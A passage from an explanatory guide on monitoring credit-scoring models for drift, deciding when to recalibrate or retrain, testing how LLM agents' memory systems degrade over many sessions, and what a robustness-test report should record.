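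A lender would not save labels in this way, because it learns borrowers' outcomes without needing an expert to label them. Ignoring unimportant inputs could still reduce the lender's false alarms. But the model's importance ranking reflects the old data, so the method could overlook an input that has only recently started to matter.

### Before the outcomes arrive

Guan and colleagues separate monitoring with true outcomes from monitoring without them. When the lender has the outcomes, it raises an alarm if performance falls more than a preset amount below its original value. Otherwise, it can compare the model's recent outputs with earlier ones. A jump in the average prediction, the share of applicants near the cutoff or the number of missing values is a reason to investigate.

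The lender can also repeat the original perturbation test on each month's applicants, but it should keep the noise the same size in euros. Suppose the standard deviation of incomes has grown from 20,000 to 25,000 euros. If the tester recalculates a 5% noise budget from the new standard deviation, the noise grows from 1,000 to 1,250 euros, and ArPPV can rise by about 25% even though the model responds to a given error exactly as before.

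Repayment problems early in a loan can warn of concept drift, which input checks can't detect. Suppose the model predicts 36 defaults per thousand loans within 24 months, and a sixth of past defaults came in the first six months. Among 10,000 new loans, the lender should then see about 60 defaults by month six. Random variation would usually leave the number between 45 and 75. If the lender sees 120, it has strong evidence of trouble 18 months before the full outcomes are known. Borrowers might be defaulting sooner with no increase in the total, so the lender should keep following the same loans. Early defaults also provide no information about applicants the lender refused.

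### When to retrain

An alarm does not always call for retraining. The right response depends on the cause:

| What the lender sees | Likely cause | First response |
|---|---|---|
| One input suddenly has many missing or zero values | Fault in the data feed | Repair the feed |
| Defaults exceed predictions at every risk level, but the ranking holds | Label shift | Recalibrate the probabilities |
| The old model ranks recent borrowers worse than a newly trained one does | Aging | Retrain |
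| Both models rank recent borrowers poorly | Harder period | Review lending limits and look for better inputs |

If a recession has multiplied every applicant's odds of default by 2.1, the lender can recalibrate the model by multiplying its predicted odds by 2.1 and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Retraining would needlessly disturb individual predictions.

Updating a model on new data can also make it less accurate on patterns it learned earlier, including rare ones that still occur. Guan and colleagues call this catastrophic forgetting. The lender should therefore compare the old and new models' accuracy on small groups of borrowers as well as on average.

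How often to retest depends on how quickly earlier models decayed. Guan and colleagues describe a study of hospital deaths in Maryland, covering 1.83 million patient records, in which models could remain effective for more than a year after training and then declined gradually. Cross-validation on the original data did not reliably predict this, so a lender should base its schedule on its own out-of-time results.

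### Agents that age through their memory

Some AI systems change during use even when nobody retrains them. For example, an agent built on a language model may store what it learns from tasks across many sessions in a memory. Its behavior then depends on that memory as well as on the model's weights.

Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, simulated such agents over timelines of 50 to 200 sessions. They planted facts in the conversations, such as a user's budget, and later asked about them. The table shows the losses by session 50 for five of the ten memory systems they tested, with the language model gpt-6-luna:

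| Memory system | Facts missing from memory | Accuracy lost on facts still stored | Changed facts answered with an old value | Extra facts lost after a model swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive RAG (searches raw conversations) | 0% | 37 points | 54% | 0% |
| MemoryOS | 0% | 22 points | 85% | 0% |
| Consolidating (rewrites its own summary) | 97% | 17 points | 4% | −1% |
| Self-managed notes | 9% | 3 points | 6% | 18% |
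| SimpleMem | 0% | 11 points | 9% | 0% |

Systems that kept everything lost no facts, but the agents increasingly confused similar entries or gave outdated values. The system that kept rewriting its summary usually gave the latest value of a changed fact but lost nearly all the facts that never changed.

The losses are not inevitable, since SimpleMem kept every fact when used with the model claude-haiku-5.5, and its other losses were 6% or less. The conversations were simulated and the facts were planted, so the figures show how agents can age but don't predict the rate in any particular business.

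A test of the language model alone would miss all of this, because its weights are the same in the last session as in the first. The agents' answers gave little warning either. As similar facts accumulated, agents that searched raw conversations rarely declined to answer and more often gave somebody else's value, though instructions to give a bare value discouraged them from expressing doubt. Direct questions also overstated the agents' reliability. Accuracy was lower when a request depended on a stored fact without naming it, such as a request to draft an email to "my gym".

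The tester should therefore copy the agent's memory at several ages and test the whole system with each copy on tasks with known answers. Further runs can identify which part of the system causes the errors. Suppose accuracy is 50% in normal use, 80% when the tester supplies the right entries from the agent's own memory, and 95% when the tester supplies the relevant passages of the original conversations. Searching the memory then accounts for 30 points of error, storing the information for 15, and the model's use of it for 5. A stronger language model that only reads the search results would do little to reduce the first two kinds of error.

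### What a report must state

Testing software can also become inactive. Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026) examined 28 tools in *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* and found that only five had received changes to their main code in the 180 days before 21 January 2026. The median time until a tool became inactive was about 3.4 years. An inactive tool may still work, but reproducing a result later may require the exact versions of the tool and the libraries it relied on.

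A report on a robustness test should state:

- the model's version and training cutoff and, for an agent, the memory and tools tested with it;
- the dates, source and number of the test records;
- which inputs the tester perturbed, how, and by how much in their original units, with the random seed;
- the formula for each score, its value and confidence interval, and the baseline model's result under the same perturbation;
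- performance against true outcomes, both on ordinary held-out data and on later data;
- the pass mark, the reason for it and the date when someone set it;
- the software version and the date of the test;
- which plausible changes the test did not cover, the date of the next test and the events that would bring it forward.
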